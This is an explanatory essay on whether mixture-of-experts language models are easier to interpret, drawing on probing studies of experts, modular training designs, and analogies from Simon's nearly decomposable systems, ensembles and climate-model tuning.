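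*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines routing sparsity as the number of active experts divided by the total number, so a smaller figure means sparser routing. The figure is 0.25 for Mixtral, about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and about 0.02 for Kimi K3.

Developers adopted this design to save money, not to make models clearer. It lets a model store far more in its parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Without intervention, a router tends to send nearly everything to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use during training, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) explain in *RouterInterp*. This penalty may work against a clear division of labour among the experts.

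The router can also do an essential part of the computation. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, x1 and x2. Expert A computes x1 − x2, and expert B computes x2 − x1. The router uses the same two numbers as its scores and runs only the expert with the higher one, at full weight. If exactly one input is 1, the router picks the expert that outputs 1. If the inputs are equal, both experts output 0. The network therefore computes XOR, which no linear function can do, although each expert is linear. Explaining both experts without the router would not explain how the network works.

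### Cleaner neurons inside experts

The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to expect the neurons in experts to be easier to interpret. An expert that handles only some tokens may have fewer concepts to store, so those concepts would not have to overlap as much.

Herbst and colleagues tested this in 12 language models with 58 concepts, including parts of speech, types of code and LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it, and trained probes that could use only k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough to recognise a concept, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for it, but if it takes dozens, the concept is spread out. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of tokens the probe flags that are real examples with the share of real examples it flags,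 and is 1 for a perfect probe.

In mixture models, a probe using a single neuron was often nearly as good as one using 64. In dense models, single-neuron probes did much worse, and adding neurons improved the results. The difference appeared in every concept category and was larger for models with sparser routing. Mixtral did better than comparable dense models but worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

A mixture has more total parameters than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic per token, so the extra parameters might explain the result. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared two models from the OLMo family with about the same total. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, while OLMo-7B is dense and uses all 7 billion. The mixture still had clearly better single-neuron probes. This is good evidence that the extra parameters alone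 aren't the cause, although models in the same family can also differ in their training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training from those of routing.

### How much of this is the router's sorting?

The probes for experts had an easier task than the probes for dense models. They received only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert, and for each concept the researchers kept the best expert in the best layer. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter, and they present the results as an upper limit for each design.

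The filter can raise the scores for reasons unrelated to the neurons. Suppose 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept. A probe that predicted "yes" for every token, regardless of neuron activations, would get an F1 score of 0.95. On a balanced sample, such as the one used for a dense model, the same probe would get 0.67.

Filtering also leaves fewer tokens to test. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of its 128 experts at a time, so an average expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens. Herbst and colleagues set aside a quarter of each sample for testing, which would leave about 80 tokens. If 128 probes each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 92% by chance on a test that short. Both effects grow as routing becomes sparser, so without a correction they could produce some of the trend across models even if all the neurons were equally muddled. Rebalancing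 the samples after filtering, and choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another, would remove both effects.

A control experiment by inneratom-ai tested the effect of the router's sorting. The researchers called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. The researchers then sorted the same tokens without using the router, by k-means, a standard method that groups similar lists of numbers. In two mixture models, the neurons looked almost as selective with this sorting.

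Sorting could do this. For example, a neuron that fires on "shore", "tide", "loan" and "debt" appears to mix two topics when the text is unsorted. If somebody divides the text into a pile about the sea and a pile about money, the neuron responds to two related words in each pile, even though the neuron hasn't changed.

In a mixture model, a router sorts the text as part of how the model works. If the router sends an expert only text about the sea, that expert's neurons never run on text about money, and a label such as "coast" correctly describes everything they do. A full explanation of those neurons still has to include why the router sends that text to that expert.

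The k-means result may also not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture model in which Tigges and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on which token the model is processing, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the control on it.

Cammarata's audits suggest a smaller difference between the designs. According to thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, dense and mixture models seem roughly similar by Cammarata's standard, and Cammarata found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3. This doesn't have to conflict with the probing results. If 90% of the neuron poles in a dense model already have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, a mixture can't improve on that by much. The probes test whether some neuron matches a concept that the researchers chose in advance, so a neuron that is easy to explain, such as one for V shapes, could still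 fail all 58 tests.

Routing probably makes individual neurons easier to label, but nobody has yet shown how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves and how much from sorting their inputs.

### Does each expert have one job?

If an expert's neurons are fairly clear and the router sends it related tokens, we might be able to describe what the expert does as a whole. Explaining a layer would then take much less work, since it has far fewer experts than neurons.

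Herbst and colleagues automatically labelled the experts in 14 layers of three models. An expert chosen by the router might still output almost nothing, so they multiplied each expert's output by the router's weight and found the 20 passages where the result was largest for that expert. A language model read these passages and the tokens the expert was promoting, then wrote a one-sentence label. Another language model used the label to separate ten new passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most labels got an F1 score above 0.8.

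The labels suggested that experts specialise in narrow tasks. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the names of chemicals after fragments such as "amine". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and one in OLMoE continues the rules of role-playing games. Researchers had previously disagreed about whether experts specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or in superficial features, such as punctuation.

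These labels can't cover everything the experts do. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert handles one token in eight. Closing brackets in LaTeX make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. Either the expert labeled for them is very rarely used, which the penalty for uneven use discourages, or it mostly processes other tokens. We can learn little about those other tokens from a label based on the 20 passages with the largest outputs.

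Herbst and colleagues also checked whether the labelled experts affect the answer. They picked 30 experts in OLMoE and wrote 20 test sentences for each, based on its label. For an expert on common idioms, a sentence might lead up to "the elephant in the room", and the expert should help to predict "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But only eight experts run at a time, so an expert can reach the top eight by doing little more than running and making the expected word more likely.

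On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases. This doesn't show that it is selective, because an expert chosen at random would be idle on 87.5% of tokens. The experts also ran consistently on their own sentences, which is more informative. The test measured each expert's direct contribution without removing the expert, so it doesn't show that the model needs that expert.

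Lasy and colleagues offer a different account of specialisation. They argue that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several, which are often unrelated. They call this superposed specialisation, by analogy with superposition in neurons.

They give two reasons to expect an expert to handle unrelated topics. First, two unrelated topics seldom occur together, so one expert can handle both without much interference. Second, the penalty for uneven use encourages the network to spread the tokens in each training batch evenly across experts. If a batch covers only a few subjects, this means sending text on the same subject to many different experts.

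To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose a given expert. They then sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features should fall into one group if the expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if the features were chosen at random. The averages were 10.8 groups for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. An expert's features are therefore more alike than randomly chosen ones, but they do not share a single subject.

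This is strong evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects. It is weaker evidence against specialization in the narrow tasks that Herbst and colleagues describe, because one operation can apply to many subjects. An expert that closes brackets might depend on features for chemistry, accounting and computer code. The groups also depend on automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which can be wrong or miss what the features have in common.

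Lasy and colleagues then combined the features into a written explanation of each expert and tested how well a language model could use it to predict when the expert would run. The explanations scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, where explanations based on the tokens each expert usually receives scored 0.30. People can therefore describe some of what the router responds to, but they have to list several conditions for each expert instead of naming a single specialty, and the list still leaves out a lot.

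### Neurons that matter together, across experts

If experts were the natural parts of a model, the neurons that matter for medicine, for example, should be in the medical experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons first and then checked which experts contained them.

The study examined six mixture-of-experts models using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. It scored each neuron by the total size of its contributions to the layer's output, taking into account the weight the router gave its expert. For each kind of text, it selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, once using 64 documents and again using another 64.

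Selections from the same kind of text shared 58 to 74% of their neurons, and selections from different kinds shared 15 to 24%. Two random selections of this size would share about 6%. So the model uses a fairly stable set of neurons for each kind of text, and removing the top neurons for one kind confirmed that the model relies on them.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the sets were stable only because the router chose the same experts each time. They calculated how much overlap to expect if both selections took the same number of neurons from each expert as before, but picked them at random within it. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. A list of the experts involved therefore leaves out a lot, because it doesn't show which neurons inside them matter.

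Expert boundaries still carry some information. For a given kind of text, 13 to 23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons selected only for that kind of text, and together they held 66 to 83% of those neurons. The router also tended to send these experts more of that text. But they also processed other kinds of text, so someone who studied only the "medical" experts would miss the part of what the model uses for medicine that lies in other experts, and would have to sort out a good deal unrelated to medicine.

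The sets of neurons don't correspond neatly to subjects. Zhou and colleagues compared the neurons selected for multiple-choice questions with those selected for tasks in the same subject or language that required written answers. The selections shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61 to 67% within one format. So a set of neurons that seems specific to medicine may partly reflect the multiple-choice format.

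Experts also appear more stable than the neurons inside them. During pre-training, the ranking of experts by importance changed little between saved versions of a model, while the ranking of neurons kept shifting. A label for an expert could therefore stay roughly right even as the mechanism inside the expert changed.

This research shows where the large contributions come from but doesn't explain what the neurons compute. Its practical use so far is compression. When Zhou and colleagues removed a quarter of the neurons, chosen from across all the experts, the six models kept 91 to 98% of their performance on average. On one model, this worked better than a leading method for removing whole experts.

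Another proposal is to explain the path a token takes through several layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) analysed about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish in gpt-oss-20b. It argues that single experts have mixed roles, but tokens that follow the same path through nine middle layers tend to share a meaning, even if the words differ.

Context also affects which experts process a word. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model built for the purpose, 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" were different when the text was about rivers instead of finance. The few experts used in both contexts mostly dealt with grammar.

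Paths may be easier to label than experts, but there are far more of them. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, even if each path uses only one expert per layer. Most will never occur, but a list of those that do could still be much longer than a list of experts.

Dividing a model into experts might also spread some of its knowledge more widely. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) disabled the ten most important attention heads in a mixture and in a dense model, then measured how often the right answer to a factual question was still among the model's first ten guesses. The score fell by less than 10% in the mixture and by more than 50% in the dense model. This makes the mixture more robust, but it also means a researcher can't explain most of its factual recall by studying only ten heads. The experiment covers attention, which both designs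 have, so it doesn't show how facts are divided among the experts.

### Training a network to have modules

Researchers looked for modules in ordinary networks before mixtures became common. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph of neurons joined by weights and looked for groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. Trained networks were typically easier to divide than networks with random starting weights. When the researchers rewarded such divisions during training, the networks became more clearly divided with little loss of accuracy.

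However, a clear division doesn't by itself explain how a network works. The network that averages the outputs of the counting and comparing networks divides perfectly into two halves, because nothing connects them before the output. A program could find these halves without showing that one counts and the other compares. The halves also don't do different parts of the task, since both compute XOR.

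EMO, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of California, Berkeley, uses experts to form modules that match subjects. Its developers wanted to be able to remove the experts that a task doesn't need, The Decoder reports in *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*. Removing experts works badly in ordinary mixture-of-experts models because their experts often respond to features that occur in every subject, such as prepositions and punctuation.

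EMO's training restricts all the tokens in a document to a shared pool of experts. Since a document usually has one subject, experts that work on the same subject are grouped together without anyone labelling the text. The developers had to measure how evenly the experts were used across many documents, because measuring it within each small batch would have spread a document's tokens over as many experts as possible. Lasy and colleagues describe this conflict.

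EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, of which it runs eight at a time. The full model performs as well as an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with the same training, and its average score falls by only about one percentage point when all but 32 experts are removed. This makes the model easier to investigate, because someone studying its medical answers can set most of the experts aside. The remaining network is smaller but still far too large to read.

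Another approach is to give each expert a role before training. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied small classifiers that combine several types of data, such as a film's poster and plot summary. Some experts have to use information found in only one source, one has to use information the sources share, and one has to use information that appears only when the sources are combined.

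The researchers tested whether explanations of these classifiers were faithful, meaning that the features identified as important actually affect the answer. For example, an explanation passes if masking the parts of a poster and summary ranked most important greatly lowers the score for "comedy". A score that hardly changes shows that the classifier was using something else.

Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different roles might still represent the data similarly, so they added a penalty for similarity between experts. The penalty made explanations more faithful on all three datasets, and also in an ordinary mixture without assigned roles. Assigning roles to experts was therefore not enough to make them behave as separate parts.

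The gain may look somewhat larger than it would in normal use, because the researchers tried 18 penalty strengths and chose the one that scored best on a measure of faithfulness. However, they used separate data for the final test and rejected any setting that lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. It is still unclear whether the same penalty would help in a large language model.

### Designs that aim for readable parts

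Other designs try to make small parts readable from the start, so that nobody has to train a sparse autoencoder afterwards. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) use pre-training to build a sparse dictionary, like the one an autoencoder learns, into the experts. One of their reasons is that adding autoencoders to a finished model makes it perform worse. MoE-X instead encourages the neurons inside each expert to be sparse.

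In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron, removes its non-linear function, and reports that this can improve both efficiency and interpretability. With experts this simple, more of the computation depends on the routing. In the XOR mixture, for example, each expert only subtracts, and the rest of the computation is the router's choice of expert. Part of the difficulty of explaining the network may therefore move from the experts to the router.

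In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) warn that routing can make training harder and limit what a model can express. Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) give unusually clear figures for a drawback of this kind in *Mixture of Wide Experts*.

In an ordinary mixture of experts, a router keeps the experts separate while they compute, but the layer then adds their outputs together in one list of numbers. Two experts with completely different jobs can therefore change the same number. To avoid this, Mankash and colleagues let each expert read the whole input but write to only one position in the output, which no other expert in that layer can change. Their models have 768 experts per layer and run 38 of them for each token.

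The researchers measured readability by having a language model describe each position from passages where its value was especially high. The score reflects how much better that description fitted new passages for the position than a description written for another position did. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders on the dense model and on the new design.

| Model | Parameters | Loss (lower is better) | Readability of outputs | Readability with an autoencoder |
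|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.452 | 0.375 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary mixture | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 | not given |
| Wide experts | 274 million | 2.417 | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The new design was the most readable, slightly more so than the dense model with an autoencoder. It also predicted text a little better than the dense model, with almost the same arithmetic per token. But the ordinary mixture, which used about 3% more arithmetic, predicted text much better than both. The typical probability that the new design gave the correct next token was about 18% lower than the ordinary mixture's. A developer who cares mainly about performance would have little reason to choose the new design.

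The ordinary mixture had the least readable outputs of the three. Herbst and colleagues found clearer neurons in mixtures, but they looked at neurons inside experts, before the layer adds up the experts' outputs. Both results can be right, because an expert may have clear neurons while the sum of several experts' outputs is harder to read than a dense layer's output.

The readable positions also made the model easier to control. Mankash and colleagues used 15 of them to detect dangerous requests and added a fixed pattern to seven positions to make the model refuse. The model began to refuse 99 of 100 dangerous requests, but also 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure made the dense model refuse only two dangerous requests and no harmless ones.

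These models are far smaller than Kimi K3, and the researchers scored the readability of only one trained copy of each design. The guarantee that experts cannot overwrite one another holds only within a layer. An expert in the next layer can write to the same position, and attention can combine several positions into a pattern that none of their labels describes.

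## When do understandable parts make a system that is hard to understand?

Organisations, economies and computer simulations can also be hard to understand even when their parts are not. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. Someone who knows every part and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. Simon asked when people can study such a system one part at a time.

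### Rooms, walls and thermometers

His main example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Inside, walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Heat flows between each pair of cubicles at some rate per degree of temperature difference. These rates can be written in a square table that lists the cubicles of each room next to one another. The building is "nearly decomposable" if all the large rates lie in square blocks along the table's diagonal, one block per room, and no rate outside the blocks is larger than some small number.

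As a result, each room behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period, the other rooms affect it only through an aggregate, such as their average temperature.

Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. The cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in one room, and at 15 and 5 in the other. Heat flows at a rate of 1 per hour between cubicles in the same room, and at 0.01 per hour between each cubicle and the one opposite it through the wall. After three hours, the cubicles in each room differ by only about 0.02 degrees, while the average temperatures of the rooms still differ by 14. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures in the building will change. The difference between the rooms takes another four days to fall to 2 degrees.

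If the wall is as thin as the partitions, so that ε is also 1, the difference between the rooms fades as fast as the differences inside them, and the rooms never settle before the building does. Anyone predicting the temperatures then has to measure every cubicle and follow every flow of heat.

People can manage four cubicles, but a large system quickly exceeds what they can remember or compute. Simon suggested that people may be largely unable to understand important systems of this kind. Someone who believes that the parts fully determine the whole may therefore still have to treat the system as a single unit in practice.

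His example of a safe shows how much harder a problem is when its parts can't be solved separately. A lock with ten dials, each with 100 settings, has 10²⁰ combinations, so a thief would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time and needs about 500 attempts.

Simon thought that most complex systems in nature and society are nearly decomposable, though *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay on his views, calls his account significantly incomplete for social processes. Simon himself noted one exception, which is that consumers are strongly linked to nearly all industries, while most industries trade heavily with only a few others. The residual stream of a language model has a similar position, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. This design allows every layer to strongly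 affect every other, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Three voters and five features

An ensemble is a set of models that vote on an answer. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that ensembles of simple models can be much harder to explain than their members, even though the members do not interact and each contributes only a "yes" or a "no". They used the same four kinds of query as Barceló and colleagues, about which inputs guarantee an answer, how few changes could reverse it, and how often it stays the same when some inputs are fixed and the others vary. They added a fifth query about the Shapley value of each input, which measures how much credit the input gets for the answer. It is calculated by revealing the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each one raises the probability of the answer, and averaging the result over all possible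 orders.

A small example shows why answering a question about each model in an ensemble doesn't answer it for their combined vote. Three linear models take five features as input, x1 to x5, each either on (1) or off (0). Let s = x1 + x2 + x3.

- Model A votes "yes" if 2s + x4 + x5 is at least 7.
- Model B votes "yes" if 2s − x4 − x5 is at least 5.
- Model C votes "yes" if 2s − x4 + x5 is at least 6.

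When every feature except x4 is on, all three models vote "yes". In this case, the smallest set of features that guarantees A's vote is x1, x2, x3 and x5. For B, it is x1, x2, x3 and x4. For C, it is x1, x2 and x3 with either of the other two. The majority vote needs only x1, x2 and x3, although the explanations for the individual models suggest that it needs at least four features. The table shows what happens when x1, x2 and x3 stay on and the other two vary.

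| x4 | x5 | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first three features guarantee the majority's answer but not any single member's vote. Each member keeps its answer in three of the four rows, while the majority keeps its answer in all four. If a second copy of A replaces C, each member still keeps its answer in three rows, but the majority fails in the top row because both copies of A vote "no" there. To explain the majority, a person has to know whether two members can fail on the same input, which separate explanations of the members leave out.

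Averaging the three models' Shapley values doesn't give the ensemble's Shapley values either. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, the average Shapley value of x5 across the three models is about 0.065, but its value for the majority vote is zero. A feature can change one model's vote without changing the ensemble's output, because a majority vote treats two votes to one the same as three to none. Averaging would work if the ensemble's output were the average of the votes.

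### Few trees, many trees and two linear models

In this example, the vote is simpler than its members. Bassan and colleagues showed how hard the queries can become in general:

| Query | A small, fixed number of decision trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Whether given inputs guarantee the answer | tractable | coNP-complete for two |
| Fewest changes that could reverse the answer | tractable | NP-complete for two |
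| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer | NP-hard even for one | Σ₂ᵖ-complete for five |
| Share of possible values that preserves the answer | tractable | #P-complete for one |
| Shapley values | tractable | #P-complete for one |

The first three queries are tractable for a single linear model, so their difficulty comes from combining models. If the number of members is unlimited, all five queries are intractable for both kinds of ensemble.

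A few decision trees remain manageable together because each input leads to one endpoint in each tree. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations of endpoints, all of which a program can examine. A forest of 100 such trees has up to 10²⁰⁰ combinations.

Linear models have no such list of endpoints. The proof that two of them can be hard to analyse together uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact total. Suppose each feature stands for one number. One model votes "yes" if the selected numbers add up to at least 1,000,000, and the other if they add up to at most 1,000,000. Each model is easy to analyse alone. For example, selecting every positive number gives the largest possible total. But both vote "yes" only if the total is exactly 1,000,000, and finding such a selection can require an enormous search.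 This is hard only when the numbers are long. If they are small whole numbers, a program can keep a list of the totals it can reach.

Bassan and colleagues proved that all five queries stay intractable even when every member is below some fixed size, as long as there can be enough members. A tiny model can check one clause of a logical formula, and a vote can combine many clauses into a formula that is hard to analyse. Bassan and colleagues therefore advise people who want explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

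For neural networks, the theorems show no such gap between an ensemble and its members. A program can quickly merge several networks and their vote into one larger network, so a method for explaining any single network would also work for ensembles. The queries are already hard to answer for one network, so dividing a large network into smaller ones that vote doesn't avoid the problem, at least in the worst case. These theorems cover only the worst case.

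### Climate models that nobody can take apart

The members of an ensemble compute their outputs before voting, whereas the parts of a climate model affect one another throughout the calculation. A general circulation model simulates the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. It uses simplified sub-models, called parameterisations, to represent processes too small for its grid, such as cloud formation.

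In 2010 the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued that scientists cannot trace a climate model's successes and failures to particular sub-models. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The sub-models interact as they run, so the model's behaviour isn't just a combination of their separate results. Programmers also add kludges, messy fixes that make the whole model work at the time. Other parts of the model may come to depend on these fixes, which makes the fixes difficult to remove.

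Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, puts more emphasis on tuning. A parameter that controls how much moisture the air takes up, for example, may combine several processes and have no clear physical meaning of its own. Modellers choose its value by checking whether the whole model gives realistic results, such as the right amount of cloud in the tropics. They take the other parameters as given, including any that are wrong, so the errors compensate for one another.

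Suppose the cloud and ocean modules of a climate model should contribute 6 and 4 units of heat, for a total of 10. The cloud module wrongly contributes 8, so modellers tune the ocean module down to 2 to get the right total. When another team later writes a correct cloud module, which contributes 6, the total drops to 8 and the new module appears to have broken the model. Comparing totals with observations can't reveal the original mistake, because any two contributions that add up to 10 will match.

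Lenhard contrasts this with Simon's story of two watchmakers. One builds each watch from stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. The other puts 1,000 parts together in one go and has to start again after every interruption. Simon estimated that the second takes about 4,000 times as long. Lenhard thinks people are wrong to imagine simulations as giant clockworks, because a watchmaker can put a finished subassembly aside and use it later, but modellers keep adjusting modules to fit the rest of the model.

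Lenhard regards tuning as an inevitable part of building simulations. He accepts that programmers could in principle avoid kludges by continually rewriting their code to preserve its structure, but he thinks they seldom have the time or incentive. He also accepts that models can lose modularity to different degrees.

### Finding the fault anyway

O'Loughlin replies that climate scientists do find the sources of errors. In one study of 15 models, some implied that the ocean carried heat north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The researchers suspected that the problem was in how the models handled clouds, so they replaced the models' cloud effects with values based on observations. When they recalculated the heat flow, it went in the right direction.

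Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran one model nearly 300 times to find out why new emissions data made its surface temperatures too high. They concluded that the main cause was the part of the model that produces clouds. A third study compared how four models simulated a plan to cool the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. One model gave different results for ozone, and the researchers traced this to chemical reactions on the particles that it left out and the other three included.

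These cases refute the claim that nobody can locate an error. O'Loughlin also points out that Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists have tracked down some errors. Much of Lenhard and Winsberg's evidence came from projects that compared dozens of models, such as one that began in 1989 with 31 modelling groups. Those models differed in so many ways that the differences in their results would have been hard to explain even if each model had been easy to understand.

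A weaker form of their argument still holds, however. They wanted scientists to know how much each sub-model contributes to a result, and the successful studies don't show this. The study of 15 models found a likely cause of the errors without determining how each model's cloud code produced them. Sometimes there may be no correct way to divide an error among sub-models. Suppose an error appears only when a new cloud module runs with an old chemistry module, so replacing either one removes it. Asking what percentage of the error comes from the cloud module makes little sense, but anyone who knows how the two modules interact understands the error completely.

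O’Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* that climate scientists who use neural networks also aim for this kind of understanding. They distinguish it from knowing that a model passes its tests and from knowing which inputs its outputs depend on. They accept that researchers achieve it only to a degree. For example, researchers still find it hard to explain how climate models produce, or fail to produce, the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large pattern of tropical weather that moves slowly east.

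### When a better part makes a worse system

Engineers who build products from machine-learning models face a similar problem, which Sculley and colleagues at Google called entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A model learns the weights for all its inputs together, so changing one input can alter every weight when the model is retrained. They summarized this as "changing anything changes everything". They also warned that improving one model in an ensemble can make the ensemble worse.

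Suppose three models vote on ten test cases. The first is wrong on cases 1, 2 and 3, the second on 4 and 5, and the third on 6 and 7. No two are wrong on the same case, so the majority is always right. An engineer then replaces the first model with one that is wrong only on cases 4 and 5. Its score rises from seven to eight, but the second model makes the same mistakes, so the majority's score falls from ten to eight. The team responsible for the first model has good reason to report an improvement, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the drop in the majority's score.

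Gradient descent creates this kind of dependence throughout a large neural network. It adjusts each parameter to reduce the error in the final output, given the current values of all the others. One part can therefore learn to correct another part's mistakes, much as the tuned ocean module does. A researcher who studied only the correcting part might find it pointless or harmful. This may be one reason why an accurate description of a neuron or an expert can leave its purpose unclear.

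### Interfaces, roles and teams

Dividing a system into modules helps most when the connections between them are weak and have a fixed meaning. In Simon's building, all anyone needs to know about a room after the first few hours is its average temperature. Engineers can also give a part a permanent role. O’Loughlin and colleagues describe a neural network for climate research with layers designed to enforce the conservation of energy. Further training can change the rest of the network without changing what those layers are for. An ordinary neuron's role, however, may shift whenever somebody retrains the model.

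Dividing a system into smaller modules makes each one simpler, but more of the system's behaviour then depends on the connections between them. *Modularity and Innovation* (2004), a paper on the design of products and organisations, found that designers who divide a system too finely can end up cycling through design changes without improving its performance.

A boundary can also hide the cause of a problem. Lenhard visited chemical engineers who were simulating an absorption column. Their simulation included commercial software that they knew was poor but whose code they could not see, so they changed their own code to make up for its faults. The simulation then gave the expected results in known cases, but the changes make sense only to somebody who knows about the hidden faults. If the supplier fixed those faults, the simulation might stop working.

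Even when every part of a system can be inspected, the knowledge needed to understand the whole may be spread among many people. According to O’Loughlin, no single scientist fully knows how a modern climate model was designed, programmed, tuned and tested. The work requires experts from many fields, and knowledge of the tuning mostly stays at the institution that did it. In the 1970s, when models were simpler and fewer people built them, a scientist could know a whole model and discuss how it differed from another with a colleague who knew that one.

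A team may understand a system that none of its members understands alone, provided they can combine what they know. The study of particles in the upper atmosphere was small enough for its researchers to do this. It covered only four models, and they drew on detailed knowledge of how each one worked and had performed before. Scientists can also make only one change to a model at a time, a rule that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed in 1979. This makes it easier to connect a change with its effects, but it can miss errors that appear only when two parts change together. With ten changes, testing every pair would take 45 more runs, and with a thousand it would take nearly 500,000.

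O'Loughlin suggests that climate scientists keep a shared record of past errors, including each one's source and how someone found it. He would start with three or four models and involve the people who built them. The record would preserve knowledge that is otherwise lost when people leave, but scientists would have to keep it up to date because later tuning can change which part causes which error.

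## What changes when a model runs on many machines or as many agents?

Operators split a model as large as Kimi K3 across several processors to fit it into memory. Moving the boundaries between processors changes only where the arithmetic happens, so the explanation of the model stays the same. The boundaries between cooperating agents matter more, because each agent has only the information the others send it.

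### One matrix product on two processors

Engineers can split a model across processors by layer, by expert or within layers, and they often combine these methods. In a split by layer, one processor runs the first few layers and passes the activations to the next processor. In a split by expert, each processor holds some of a layer's experts, and the software sends each token to the processors that hold its chosen experts. In a split within layers, every processor holds a slice of each weight matrix.

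The split within layers looks the most drastic, because it can cut through a single sum. Suppose a layer has the four inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1, and two outputs:

- output 1 = 1·2 + 4·1 + 2·3 − 1·1 = 11
- output 2 = 0·2 + 3·1 − 1·3 + 5·1 = 5

Processor A takes the weights for the first two inputs and gets 6 and 3. Processor B takes the rest and gets 5 and 2. Adding their results gives 11 and 5, as before. If W_A and W_B are the two slices of the matrix, and x_A and x_B are the matching parts of the input, then

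Wx = W_A·x_A + W_B·x_B

This is true for every input, because it only regroups the terms of a sum. The processors must add their partial sums before they apply a function such as ReLU. For example, partial sums of 3 and −5 add up to −2, which ReLU turns into 0, but applying ReLU to each one before adding would give 3. If the software follows this order, the network computes the same function on eight processors as on one, at least in exact arithmetic, and any correct explanation of it remains correct.

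The cut also doesn't show how the network is organised. The rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building exchange little heat, but processors A and B have to exchange results in every layer.

### Recording three billion tokens

The split makes activations harder to collect. A researcher who recorded only processor A's results would get 6 and 3, which are not the layer's outputs. Recording both processors after they combine their results would store every output twice.

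Goodfire's own report, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, describes how the company's engineers dealt with this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3. The model has a trillion parameters, and the engineers split each layer across eight processors. To train a sparse autoencoder on the model, they wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of the English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens per second, collecting them would have taken nearly a year.

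They therefore modified SGLang, a program that runs large models quickly for many users. It does this partly by joining unrelated texts into one long list of tokens and cutting long texts into chunks, so the engineers had to label every set of activations with the text and position it came from. A mistake here could be hard to notice. If the labels were off by one token, the autoencoder would train just as well, but the examples for a "Texas" feature would highlight the word after "Texas".

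The engineers recorded the activations at a point where the eight processors had already combined their results, so they did not have to assemble the pieces. They also copied the activations to a separate area of the processor's memory before writing them to disk, so that the writes did not delay the model. A group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such groups could finish the job in six hours. Goodfire estimated that a simpler method on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

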